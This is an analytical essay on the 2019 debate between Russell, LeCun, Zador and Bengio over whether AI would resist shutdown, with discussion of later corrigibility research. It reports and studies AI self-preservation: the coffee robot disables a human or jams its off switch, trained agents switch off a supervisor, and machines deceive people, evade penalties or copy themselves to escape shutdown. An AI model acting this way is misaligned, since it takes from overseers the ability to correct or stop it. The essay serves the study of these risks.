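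With a free and perfectly reliable forcefield, the robot in Russell's example has a second way to be sure of its reward of 1, so it no longer has any reason to prefer killing. If killing carries even a tiny risk, the forcefield is better. Zador was right to this extent, and "necessarily" is too strong for any world in which the robot has gentler options. But in every version the robot still makes sure that nobody can switch it off, which Russell replied was "also one of the things we are trying to avoid". If the robot's objective were harmful, people could not stop it, even if it had hurt nobody to protect the switch. Zador offered the forcefield as an objection, but it supports Russell's main point that a machine could protect itself without any instinct to do so.

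Zador did not accept the comparison with 2 + 2 and suggested another. If the task is to find an X and a Y that add up to 4, the killer coffee robot is like the answer X = 642, Y = −638. He wrote that it is a solution, but "not a particularly natural or likely or good solution".

The comparison works better for the version with the forcefield than for Russell's original. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 4 solves the equation equally well, but an MDP ranks policies by their expected reward. In Russell's example, the policy that most people would call natural is worth 0.99 and the murderous one is worth 1, so only the second is optimal. The natural policy would be optimal only if something made it score higher than the murderous one, such as a risk of retaliation or a penalty for harming people, which was LeCun's answer.

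Zador's point is stronger for machines that learn, because training may never lead them to try the strange solution. But the first solution a machine finds is not always safe. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller language models on other problems from the collection by Leike and colleagues, and found that the models settled on behaviour that earned reward quickly before they discovered the safer alternative.

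### What the example proves

Russell's example describes a decision problem in which a machine whose reward depends only on coffee does best by disabling a human. One such case is enough to refute the claim that a machine would do this only if somebody gave it a drive for survival or dominance. Russell won the argument on this point, and neither the retaliation nor the forcefield changes that. He told Zador that arguing about whether to put such emotions into machines was "completely missing the point".

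A single case cannot show how often real machines would face similar conditions. It also does not prove Russell's suggestion to Vanity Fair that every goal gives a machine a reason to stay on. Leike and colleagues point out that a machine can instead have a reason to switch itself off. If it gets zero reward once it is off, it does better by staying on when its expected reward from continuing is positive, and by switching itself off when that reward is negative. A robot that lost a point for every step and had no chance of finding coffee would do best to shut down at once. Leike and colleagues wanted a machine that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions, but reward alone produces that indifference only if the expected future reward is exactly zero.

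*Fetch The Coffee!* raises a different doubt about how far the example applies, arguing that Russell's wording suggests two very different machines at once. One is a specialised coffee robot, much like a robot vacuum cleaner with a cup holder. It knows the button that kills a human only as "Button A", so it is dangerous only in the way that industrial machinery is. The other is a general-purpose servant that understands the sentence "Fetch the coffee" and could just as easily fetch cakes. It has to infer that the person wants the coffee now, that the coffee should not be frozen, and that it should not take an absurdly long route. It would be odd if the servant got all of this right and then concluded that killing someone on the way was fine.

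This is a good reason not to generalise too quickly from a toy MDP to a superintelligent servant, but it doesn't show that the servant would be safe. One reader replied with the example of a robot that people train by rating how well it fetches coffee. They penalise it for spills, so it learns to avoid spilling. But its training never includes a chance to deliver the coffee faster by killing someone, so it could become very good at fetching coffee without learning not to kill.

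Thorstad sets out the further assumptions needed to conclude that a machine with reason to preserve itself as a means to its goals poses a risk of catastrophe. A machine may have several goals, and one of them may be to respect what people want. Staying switched on could help it with one goal and hinder it with another, so its behaviour depends on all its goals and the weight each has. He adds that the situation also matters. Many goals would be badly set back by an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, so a machine with those goals would have reason to accept a shutdown that prevented one. For example, a robot whose only goal is to serve coffee to customers needs there to be customers. Thorstad objects that people who rely on the argument seldom state or defend the stronger assumptions it needs. He does not claim that these considerations make machines safe.

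Russell did state one such assumption in the thread, that the machine has a fixed objective and takes it to be fully known. He called this the "standard model" and wrote that it covered "pretty much all present-day AI systems". A robot built this way is certain that only coffee counts, so a person reaching for the off switch gives it no reason to reconsider. It learns only that *p* has gone up, which makes the button more attractive. Thorstad describes a different agent that cares about avoiding harm and treats a shutdown request as evidence that continuing could end badly. This agent may prefer to shut down, because the person might have noticed something it missed. Russell similarly proposed that people stop building machines on the standard model and build ones that are uncertain about what people want.

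## LeCun's case that designers would build in safeguards

LeCun did not think that people needed a new kind of machine. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence* he left the logic of Russell's example alone and relied on his five reasons to think the danger avoidable. He later called them "escalating solutions", there to prevent a catastrophe if the simpler safeguards failed. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment under Pace's copy of the debate that each of the five resembles an existing line of research:

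| LeCun's reason | Research that Byrnes matched with it |
|---|---|
| The robot has no use for self-preservation once it has delivered the coffee | AI with limited or short-term tasks |
| Only a very stupid designer would leave out safeguard terms | Limits on what an AI does, and AI that follows norms |
| Designers can add new terms to the objective later | *Corrigibility*: AI that lets people correct it or turn it off |
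| Every machine is open to physical attack | *Boxing*: keeping an AI confined |
| A machine built only to stop a rogue AI would beat it | AI that helps to make other AI safe |

Byrnes thought all five ideas seemed reasonable but were much harder to carry out than they look, and he complained that LeCun was discouraging people from working on them. Another reader thought Byrnes was too generous in matching the last idea, LeCun's defensive machine, to a kind of research that is very different from it.

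### One cup or a steady supply

LeCun wrote, "Once the robot has brought you coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears." This is correct in Russell's example, because the robot has no more reward to gain after the delivery. Staying on and shutting down are both worth 0, so it has no reason to resist. That is a good argument for giving powerful machines small tasks with a clear end. But it doesn't protect the human in the example, because the robot presses the button before it delivers the coffee.

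The protection also disappears if the order is "keep the coffee coming". Suppose the robot is to bring 1,000 cups, each worth 1, and the human has a 1 percent chance of switching it off before each cup. If the robot leaves the human alone, it can expect to deliver about 99 cups. If it disables the human first, it delivers all 1,000. Disabling the human therefore gains it about 901 cups, compared with a hundredth of a cup when the order was for one coffee. LeCun seems to have seen the difference, because his next point was specifically about "open-ended objectives".

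### Would anyone leave out the brakes?

LeCun said one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. He had already used his comparison with a car without brakes in a Facebook post, which Luke Muehlhauser quoted in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016). LeCun wrote there that a robot takeover would take many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that you can't turn off.

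Rossi made a milder version of the argument. She wrote that it would be odd to design a robot that could kill people or prevent its own shutdown without also giving it guidelines and priorities that put a human life above getting coffee. She accepted that value alignment was still a research challenge, but expected that combining symbolic reasoning with machine learning would bring it closer.

When she asked why anyone would build unaligned machines, Mallah answered that there are too many caveats to add each one explicitly to an objective function, and that people have strong motives to make money from AI before it is safe enough.

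To show that people already give machines and companies flawed objectives, Russell pointed to social media feeds that maximise clicks and, crediting the inventor Danny Hillis, to fossil-fuel companies that maximise profit. He also told readers to look up Jacky Alciné, a software developer whose photos of himself and a friend Google's software had labelled as gorillas. A program that minimises its total number of errors counts that label as no worse than mistaking a cup for a bowl. Presumably nobody at Google wanted this, but the designers had not accounted for some errors being worse than others, which seems an obvious omission in hindsight.

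LeCun conceded that early cars had no seat belts and that early jetliners lost wings. A driver would notice missing brakes at the first corner, but the need for seat belts becomes clear only after a crash. If a missing safeguard in an AI is like missing brakes, LeCun is right that designers are unlikely to overlook it. If it is more like a missing seat belt, they may well build the machine first and learn from an accident. LeCun later accepted something like this in a statement reproduced in *yann lecun on agi and ai safety*, where he expected "iterative refinement", with mistakes that might hurt some people but would not wipe out humanity.

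A reader of *Fetch The Coffee!* offered a different comparison. Suppose you had a mathematical proof that typing random characters into a certain computer would probably make it explode. Even if you didn't intend to type random characters, you would want to know what sets off the explosion before you typed anything. Another reader thought LeCun pictured a computer that explodes only in response to a narrow range of foolish inputs. The disagreement is about how many of the objectives a sensible designer might write are dangerous. The essay suggests a reason LeCun might be right. A machine that can work out what people mean by a request may have some of the safeguards without designers adding them separately.

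### What a penalty can and cannot do

The coffee example shows how a safeguard term would work. Let *K* be a penalty for disabling the human, with *p* and the value of the coffee as before. The robot's expected reward is then:

- 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone
- 1 − *K* if it presses the button

The robot leaves the human alone whenever the penalty *K* is greater than the probability *p*. With *p* at 0.01, a penalty of 0.02 is enough. Since *p* can't exceed 1, a designer who sets *K* above 1 doesn't need to estimate *p*. LeCun told Russell that such behaviour was "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective", and in this case a single term prevents it.

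The penalty has to grow with the task. For the order of 1,000 cups, *K* must be greater than about 901. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a similar threshold in a simulation where a "mother" supervises a "child" agent and can interrupt its rewards. In the training world, the calculated break-even point is where the child's reward for care is about 0.82 times its own reward. Below that ratio, the child does better by switching the mother off, and some trained agents frequently did so when their own reward was high enough.

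Now suppose the robot can also jam the signal from the off switch, which the designer did not anticipate. Jamming carries no penalty, so, like Zador's forcefield, it earns the full reward of 1. The robot spares the human and jams the signal. The designer can add a penalty for jamming, but the robot will then look for the best method that still carries no penalty. This is Mallah's point about caveats. Russell had argued more generally, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, that if an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, the best solution will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

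LeCun's best reply would be to penalise any situation in which people are unable to switch the robot off. A single term could cover every such situation, whether the robot has locked a door, jammed a signal or hurt somebody. But the robot would need a reliable way to recognise these situations. It could also leave the switch working and deceive people so that they never wanted to use it.

Designers could also reward the robot for being switched off. If the reward is 1, the same as for the coffee, the robot has no reason to interfere. If the reward is lower, the robot still has some reason to prevent the shutdown, and if it is higher, the robot has a reason to cause one. Both are failures by the standard in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which is a machine that people can turn off safely, that neither blocks nor forces its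 own shutdown, and that otherwise does its job well. Thorstad describes a more general result, Thornley's theorem that, under certain assumptions, any agent that is not indifferent to shutdown will reliably prevent or cause it.

Setting the reward for shutting down at exactly the right level may not be enough either. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey considered a robot that can bypass its shutdown button. An exact reward stops the robot from bypassing the button when that would leave it slightly worse off, but not when it brings even a tiny benefit, such as being able to reuse the button's parts. A very large reward made the robot accept shutdown, but also made it shut down when it was working properly, which left it useless.

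*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a broader negative result about a class of environments in which a machine can, among other things, shut down or rewire its own reward to more than twice the most it could otherwise earn. No single reward added up over time can make a machine meet a standard set of five criteria for corrigibility across all these environments. The paper proposes keeping safety in separate rewards that take priority over the task, so that no amount of coffee could outweigh a human life. The machine compares its options by safety first and considers the task only among those that pass, much as words in a dictionary are sorted by their second letter only when their first letters match. This is close to the "priorities" that Rossi wanted, and it supports her and LeCun's view that careful design can help. It also suggests that adding a few simple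 terms to the objective is not always enough, and somebody still has to define what counts as safe.

### Children, laws and firmware

LeCun said designers would have to be "rather incompetent" not to include a way to add new terms to a machine's objective when it behaved badly in a way they had not foreseen. He argued that people have been correcting one another's values for millennia. Parents teach children how to behave, and laws deter adults from crime. Societies even use laws to manage corporations and governments, which he described as "super-human and super-intelligent entities".

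LeCun expected machines to be much easier to correct than any of these, because their owners can edit the objective directly or "physically modify" the firmware, the software built into a device. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that people could teach a machine to behave without reprogramming it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a mechanism, credited to Christiano, that would support his case. Under this mechanism, training that rewards a machine for deferring to people and penalises it for avoiding shutdown may plausibly produce a stable willingness to accept correction.

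These are real advantages, but they only help if the machine lets people edit it. An amendment that would stop the robot from fetching coffee would defeat its goal just as a shutdown would, so Russell's calculation applies to both. This is why Bostrom listed keeping one's final goals unchanged as an instrumental goal. Parents can correct a small child because the child is weaker than they are and grows up slowly. LeCun's argument needs something similar to be true of machines, or else machines that have no incentive to resist correction.

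Designers may also have access to a machine's inner workings without knowing what to change. A neural network stores what it has learned in a very large set of numbers called *weights*. *quick takes on ai is easy to control* calls access to the weights a reason for hope, but says there is a "huge gap" between having them and understanding what happens inside the network, and that research on closing that gap is slow. Being able to replace a bad objective is also of limited use without a good one to replace it with. LeCun later proposed a machine in which a built-in cost function serves as the hardwired objective. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argued that nobody yet knows how to write a cost function that would give strong reason to expect the machine to be both controllable and capable of difficult intellectual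 work.

LeCun and Russell drew opposite lessons from corporations. LeCun admitted that laws occasionally fail to control corporations and governments, and called that a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI. He said that the problems Russell described were problems of law, economics and policy, not of AI as such, and that people dealt with them by changing incentives, as Facebook had done when it stopped maximising clicks. He denied that anyone was likely to endanger humanity by accident, writing that "existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such."

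Russell asked whether anyone had explicitly designed climate change. People created the corporation to maximise a fixed objective, profit, he wrote, and nobody meant it to endanger humanity. But fossil-fuel companies, he argued, became extremely powerful and, in some relevant senses, superintelligent. They had anticipated global warming five decades earlier and run a campaign that "outwitted the rest of the human race", winning in the real world even though they lost the academic argument.

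A corporation is an imperfect model of an AI, because its people have goals besides profit and can leave or go to the press. Russell also said only that "many argue" that climate change is an existential or near-existential threat. Still, one large harm that nobody designed is enough to cast doubt on LeCun's sweeping claim. The example also bears on his argument about amendments. Everyone could see in principle how to change the companies' incentives, for instance by taxing carbon, but Russell complained that the companies used their power to stop it.

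### Physical attack and specialised defenders

If the objective failed and nobody could amend it, LeCun thought people could still attack the machine, because physics limits the power of even the most intelligent machine, and its size and needs make it vulnerable. He wrote that the attack would not take much intelligence, since a virus can kill a person despite being infinitely less intelligent.

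This is convincing for a robot in an office, which has a body, a battery and a plug, but less so for software. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres at once, and that a rogue AI trying to avoid shutdown could quickly copy itself to other servers it had access to. Stopping it might then mean shutting down large parts of the internet. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Michael Vermeer (2025) examined that option, along with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse and a specialised AI deployed against the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), the study found that none of the three was reliable and that all would bring great uncertainty and severe collateral damage. The study considered the extreme case of a rogue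 AI that has already spread around the world, so the findings are of little use for judging whether one could be stopped earlier.

LeCun's final safeguard was a specialised AI designed only to neutralise an evil superintelligence. He wrote that it would "win every time" if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. In the 2016 post that Muehlhauser quoted, he had argued that the defender could devote all its power to one goal, while the rogue machine would have to use some of its own to take over the world. He gave the example of a $30 chess toy that can beat most people at chess. He had marked that post as "not being really serious", so Muehlhauser ignored the idea, but LeCun repeated it in 2019 without the disclaimer.

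The argument has some merit, since crude, targeted attacks sometimes defeat much more sophisticated systems. But a chess program wins a game whose rules both sides must follow. A defender in the real world would have to recognise the rogue machine, reach all its copies, and be ready before the rogue machine had gathered more computing power than the defender. A general machine might also build specialised weapons of its own.

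Bengio worried, and thought Russell did too, that defensive robots could make matters worse, because they would carry weapons and might also have misaligned objectives. LeCun replied that he was thinking of police, not soldiers, and that their "jurisdiction" would cover only AI systems. That limit would be another safeguard term, so it would have to work at least as well as the one that had failed in the machine they were policing.

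If one of LeCun's five defences failed, the others would be more likely to fail too, because an AI clever enough to find a gap in its objective would probably also be better than most at resisting amendments and attacks. The defences would be formidable together if they failed independently. If each then had a one-in-ten chance of failing, all five would fail in only one case in 100,000.

### Could AI set the objectives of other AI?

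Bengio agreed with LeCun that people have much more control over machines than over one another. He added that some future AI might surpass human intellect in ways that would "foil our attempts" to give it a harmless objective. LeCun answered that if people could build such a system, they could also build an equally powerful one to set the first system's objective, "sort of like the discriminator in GANs".

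A *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator might produce pictures, which the discriminator learns to distinguish from real ones. The generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. The discriminator in effect supplies the generator's objective, so nobody has to write down what makes a picture look real. LeCun hoped that one AI could likewise judge another's behaviour without a person listing every caveat.

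Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased, as do "critics", the networks that estimate how well an agent is doing in actor-critic reinforcement learning. For that reason, he said, researchers use the critic as a baseline to make the agent's learning less noisy, rather than as the agent's objective. He also pointed out that if the discriminator stops learning while the generator continues, the generator converges on a single kind of output unless another term rewards it for variety.

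A judge that sets a powerful machine's objective could fail in the same way. The machine would search for whatever behaviour the judge rated highest, including behaviour that the judge rated highly by mistake. It would help if the judge kept learning, but there is no supply of correct moral decisions as clear as the supply of real pictures that a discriminator can learn from. Bengio still thought learned objectives might be more robust than hard rules, but he concluded that there was much more research to do. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) expresses doubt about a related plan to build an AI that is expert at AI research and then have it solve alignment.

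### Russell's robot that is unsure what people want

Russell saw "no hope" of working out the right values in advance and putting them into a machine. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes three ways to stop a machine from resisting shutdown. Designers can alter its reward so that it is indifferent to shutdown, which resembles LeCun's safeguard terms. They can build it to act as if shutdown will never happen, as the program Rainbow in effect did in the warehouse game. Or they can make it uncertain about its reward and let it learn from people, which is what Russell proposed.

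Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who include Russell, worked out how this would affect an off switch. In their *off-switch game*, a robot wants to do what is best for a human but is not sure what that is. It has an action in mind and can do one of three things:

- act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the off switch
- switch itself off
- defer, by telling the human what it plans and waiting while she either allows it or switches the robot off

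Suppose the robot is deciding whether to bring coffee into a meeting. It assigns a 0.6 probability to this being worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 probability to it being worth −10, because the interruption would ruin the meeting. The human knows which is true. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot leaves its off switch alone and lets the human decide, the human allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Deferring is worth 4 more than acting at once, which is the expected loss that the human prevents.

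The switch is valuable to the robot because of what the human knows. If lightning switched the robot off in 40 percent of cases, whether the action was good or bad, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than the 2 the robot could expect from acting at once. A robot built on the standard model treats a person reaching for the switch much as it would treat lightning.

This addresses the problem Mallah raised with long lists of caveats. The designer doesn't have to penalise jamming the switch, locking the door and everything else separately, because all of them would deprive the robot of useful information. In the thread, Russell described the wider aim as machines that are "minimally invasive" and leave alone the parts of the world whose value is unclear to them. He advised against using reinforcement learning with a fixed objective in systems that deal with people, because such systems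 will learn to manipulate those people. Bengio said he liked the approach.

LeCun also objected to Russell's diagnosis on the grounds that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. Developers trained a system in advance, he wrote, and it then carried out its task without regard to the objective, so it could not spontaneously depart from what it had learned. Russell thought people could see that fixed objectives would become a problem without knowing how future systems would pursue them more successfully.

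### When the robot stops deferring

In the off-switch game, the robot defers to the human only if it is uncertain enough and the human is reliable enough. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. In the example above, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is more than the 2 from acting as long as *e* is below 0.4. But if the robot is 99 percent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10*e*, so it bypasses any human who errs more than 1 percent of the time. In this example, the robot defers only if it thinks the human is less likely than itself to be wrong.

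Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot completely certain of what a human wants gains nothing by deferring to that human, even if the human is perfectly rational, and will not defer to a human who makes mistakes. They argued that ignoring an unreliable human is sometimes right. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. That is sensible, but an overconfident machine might also judge adults too unreliable to defer to.

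Designers can't solve this just by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with too much uncertainty defers readily but does less good, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. They advised designers to represent the uncertainty accurately. They also assumed particular mathematical forms for the robot's beliefs and the human's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes those assumptions as unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors, which depends on only five statistics.

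Carey objected that the robot's uncertainty might be wrong. In one of his examples, there is a 10 percent chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the robot's reward function, and the robot does not allow for this. In half of those cases it goes ahead with something disastrous, whatever the human tells it, and loses 50. That lowers the average result by 2.5, and the most anyone can gain from the game is 2. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey, the human can achieve an average of 0.9, but only until the robot finds a way around the button.

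Carey argued that people most need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake, so the switch should not depend on the designers having described the robot's uncertainty correctly. He preferred a mechanism that would work as long as one small, verified part of the system worked. This is closer to LeCun's brakes than to Russell's uncertain robot, though Carey had no satisfactory design for it either.

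The robot can also be wrong about the human. She may press the switch because she has seen a danger or because she has made a mistake. *The Veto Variable* notes that behaviour alone cannot reveal both what people want and how rational they are. The robot must assume something about one to learn the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another limitation. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and only then decide whether to go ahead.

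Russell later helped to show that even a rational human and a well-designed robot are not always enough. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. In their main example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code is worth the following to both of them, and not running it is worth 0:

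| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | +3 | −5 |
| **New system** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, which is worth 1 on average. The two average 1.75 if the assistant instead runs code for the old version without asking and asks only about code for the new version. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational.

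Garber and colleagues also proved that an assistant can always defer to the human without loss if she knows everything it knows. But they found cases in which telling the human more made the assistant defer less. In the file example, the human is better off when the assistant doesn't ask, because the two share the same payoff. However, she could not easily tell this assistant from one that had bypassed her because it was wrong about what she wanted.

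## Bengio's middle position and what each side conceded

Bengio liked Russell's idea of a machine that is uncertain about what people want, but he also shared some of LeCun's optimism, which made him a natural moderator. After Russell's sarcasm about 2 + 2 and LeCun's remark about brakes, he set out the argument so far in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence* as a series of moves:

1. LeCun and Zador say people would be stupid to give AI explicit instincts for dominance.
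2. Russell answers that nobody has to. Dangerous behaviour may arise from imperfect value alignment and from subgoals that the machine sets itself.
3. LeCun and Zador say people would be stupid not to program in proper "laws of robotics".
4. Russell answers that value alignment is unsolved and may be intractable. Some gap will always remain, and a powerful AI could exploit it, much as powerful corporations often act legally but immorally.
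5. LeCun and Zador say people could build defensive robots to destroy any AI that went rogue.
6. Russell, as Bengio read his joke about the NRA, thinks such robots could make matters worse.

The phrase in the third move comes from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. In Scientific American, Zador and LeCun had cited his First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction.

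The summary is fair to both sides, though "intractable" slightly overstates Russell's position. He had ruled out only one way of solving the problem and was proposing another.

### How much risk is acceptable?

Bengio thought the dispute came down to whether people could handle misaligned values. He was not sure they could, but thought it reasonable to expect that they would in the future. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent probability of fixing the problem, while Russell was not willing to take such a risk with human existence.

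About 7.7 billion people were alive in 2019, so a 0.1 percent risk of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 7.7 million lives, even without counting future generations. Research that removed a tenth of that risk would save 770,000 lives in expectation. Someone who is almost certain that things will go well can therefore still have a strong reason to support safety work.

The 99.9 percent was Bengio's illustration. LeCun and Zador had not offered a figure and did not adopt his. LeCun was also counting on further safeguards if the objective went wrong, so in his view failing to solve value alignment would not necessarily mean extinction.

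Bengio suggested that the two sides might differ less about the odds than about what odds they could accept. That doesn't quite fit LeCun's later reply, which denied that there was "a high risk" of building an existential threat by accident. This is a claim about the odds. Neither he nor Russell gave numbers, so it is impossible to tell how much of their disagreement was about probability and how much was about tolerance for risk.

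### One greedy or foolish person

Bengio then raised a worry he thought the others had hardly discussed. Even if experts knew how to prevent rogue AI, he asked, how could anyone guarantee that "no single human will act stupidly" and release a dangerous system? He thought someone was more likely to do this out of greed for power than stupidity, and that it would be a serious concern even if the AI weren't superintelligent.

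Bengio had said similar things before. In a January 2019 interview with Nature, he called the dangers of abuse "very real" and said people had to "raise flags before bad things happen", according to Common Dreams' *Pioneer in Field Warns Dangers Posed by Artificial Intelligence 'Very Real'* (2019). He told the Future of Life Institute that one of the greatest dangers was people using AI irresponsibly or for personal gain, and that a more equal society would make this less likely.

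This worry exposes a weakness in LeCun's argument. He asked why "we" would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes, as if everyone who builds AI were one sensible designer. Suppose that 1,000 groups can each build a dangerous machine, and that each has an independent 99.9 percent chance of doing it safely. The chance that all of them do it safely is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 percent. Real developers are not independent, because they copy one another's precautions and mistakes, and far fewer than 1,000 might be able to build such a machine. Even so, a small risk from each project can add up to a large risk across the industry.

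Bengio extended the idea of value alignment to people and companies. He said the interests of the powerful may differ from the common good, and gave corruption and companies that lie to sell cigarettes or oil as examples. AI could make this worse by concentrating power in one person or organisation. He wanted research on how machines could learn moral values, and public policies to reduce the chance of someone building AI without proper failsafes. He also suggested fining companies that harm the common good even when they break no explicit law, and preventing any person, company or AI from gaining too much power.

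Zador and LeCun partly agreed, since they had listed weaponisation "by bad actors" among the real risks in their op-ed. They had also written that even in the worst case robots would remain "under our command", which is little reassurance if the person in command is the danger. Nobody in the thread answered this worry directly.

### What each side conceded

By the end, the participants had granted one another quite a lot:

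| Speaker | What he conceded | His words |
|---|---|---|
| Zador | Value alignment matters, and nobody has solved it | "important, and that it is not a solved problem" |
| LeCun | Good objectives are hard to design | "We certainly agree that designing good objectives is hard" |
| LeCun | Nobody can foresee everything that an objective will lead to | "not all consequences of a fixed set of incentives can be predicted" |
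| LeCun | People have to be able to change objectives | "must be updatable" |
| Bengio | People control machines' objectives more than they control each other's | "we indeed have much more control over machines than humans" |
| Bengio | The media's picture of the danger is misleading | "quite different from the terminator scenarios" |
| Russell | Facebook managed to correct a bad objective | "Fortunately they were able to reset it" |

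Zador accepted that AI would have profound consequences, some of them bad, as other inventions had. He wrote that people had once recited the entire *Odyssey*, but books weakened their memories. He added that better food production contributed to an epidemic of obesity, and that social media was disrupting politics in ways that surprised him. But he still considered killer robots a distraction from more serious issues, unless the term was only a metaphor for all the frightening things AI might bring.

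Zador's examples fit Russell's argument better than Zador seems to have intended. Making people fat or forgetful was an unintended side effect of pursuing something else, which is also how Russell expected AI to do harm.

Russell immediately qualified his remark about Facebook. He wrote that one had to assume the platform was still optimising some fixed objective, and that people could not switch it off because it belonged to a corporation built to maximise profit. He made a more general concession when he compared his concern to what economists call *externalities*, the costs that a business imposes on others without paying for them. For Russell, these were things that the objective function leaves out and that the system damages while optimising it. He agreed that taxes and fines can correct air pollution, which is relatively easy to measure, unless the polluter is too powerful. This partly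 supports LeCun's view that law and economics can deal with bad objectives. But Russell thought the remedy would work much less well when a system manipulates what people want and believe, because that damage is very hard to price.

No participant announced a change of mind in the thread, and some of the concessions were not new. LeCun had said on Lex Fridman's podcast a month earlier that a badly specified objective could make a powerful machine dangerous, and the op-ed already warned of "unknown unknowns". Bengio agreed that the Terminator was misleading, but this did not weaken Russell's case, since Russell had dismissed Hollywood's version of the danger in 2016. Zador went further than the op-ed when he said that value alignment was unsolved, but he did not say that he had ever believed otherwise. Bengio later grew more worried, and wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he "would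 really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

### LeCun's four points and the one that remained

Near the end of the thread, LeCun listed four things on which he thought he and Russell might agree, numbering them from zero:

- (0) Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives.
- (1) Objective functions must therefore be updatable.
- (2) People must update them to correct bad effects whenever these emerge.
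- (3) There should be an easy way to train minor aspects of an objective through simple interaction, much as people educate children, without reprogramming the machine.

Point 0 makes a bad objective look like a mistake competent designers could make, as early carmakers did when they left out seat belts, rather than an obvious error like leaving out brakes. LeCun's case then depends mainly on points 1 and 2, which concern the ability to correct a mistake after it appears.

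He also said they perhaps disagreed about the risk of "inadvertently" producing a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a badly designed objective that people could not modify. He put "(somehow)" before "un-modifiable", apparently because he saw no obvious reason for an objective to become impossible to change.

Russell's coffee robot would resist a change to its objective just as it would resist shutdown. So Russell could accept that objectives must be updatable and still deny that a machine built on the standard model would let people update them. His complaint about Facebook suggests another way an objective could become hard to change. The company's engineers could alter Facebook's objective whenever they liked, but the people it affected could not.

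Bengio replied that he agreed with the list but was concerned about the gradual increase in the power of some agents, which in 2019 were mostly large companies and some governments and might later include AI systems. When agents were "just weak humans", he wrote, a bad law or a misaligned objective did only limited, local damage. He expected that smarter agents would more easily exploit any gap between their objective and what people wanted, and that failures by more powerful agents would do more damage, perhaps threatening the whole of society. People would then have little warning and little time to react.

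The two effects multiply, so if doubling an agent's power doubles both its chance of finding a loophole and the damage it does with it, the expected harm quadruples. LeCun's second point, that people should correct bad effects as they emerge, requires them to notice the harm and change the objective before the damage becomes irreversible. Bengio was pointing out that a method that has worked for weak agents may stop working for strong ones, though he did not claim that correction would always be impossible.

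### What economists know about agents

Economists study a similar situation, the *principal-agent problem*, in which a principal hires an agent to act on its behalf but cannot see everything the agent knows and does. The agent can use this to gain more than the principal would otherwise have to pay, and economists call the excess *agency rents*.

The economist Robin Hanson used this research to argue against a fear much like Bengio's. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* he responded to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described automated systems gaining influence until people could no longer recover from a widespread failure. Hanson objected that this scenario did not fit what economists found about agents who fail their principals.

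*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) found that the research offered less reassurance than Hanson thought. Economists usually study agents who are no more capable than their principals. After an extensive search and conversations with several specialists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which excludes the case that worried Russell, in which a machine finds a harmful shortcut that nobody anticipated.

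The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that such a case is easy to model. In his example, a principal rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide and knows only one way to do it, capturing and storing the carbon. If a chemical reaction would also reduce it but indirectly kill everyone, the principal may be rewarding the agent for using that reaction. Garrett thought economists gave such models little attention because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumptions. For the same reason, Carlier and Davidson wrote, LeCun could not use the models to find out whether the simple terms he wanted to add to an objective covered every danger.

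The research neither confirms nor refutes Bengio's claim that smarter agents cheat more easily. Agency rents tend to be larger when a task is complex and hard to monitor, which supports him. But competition between agents tends to reduce them, and that competition could be fierce because AI is easy to copy. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) is more hopeful about the economics, and argues that economics already has concepts for AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals.

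### Was it too early to worry?

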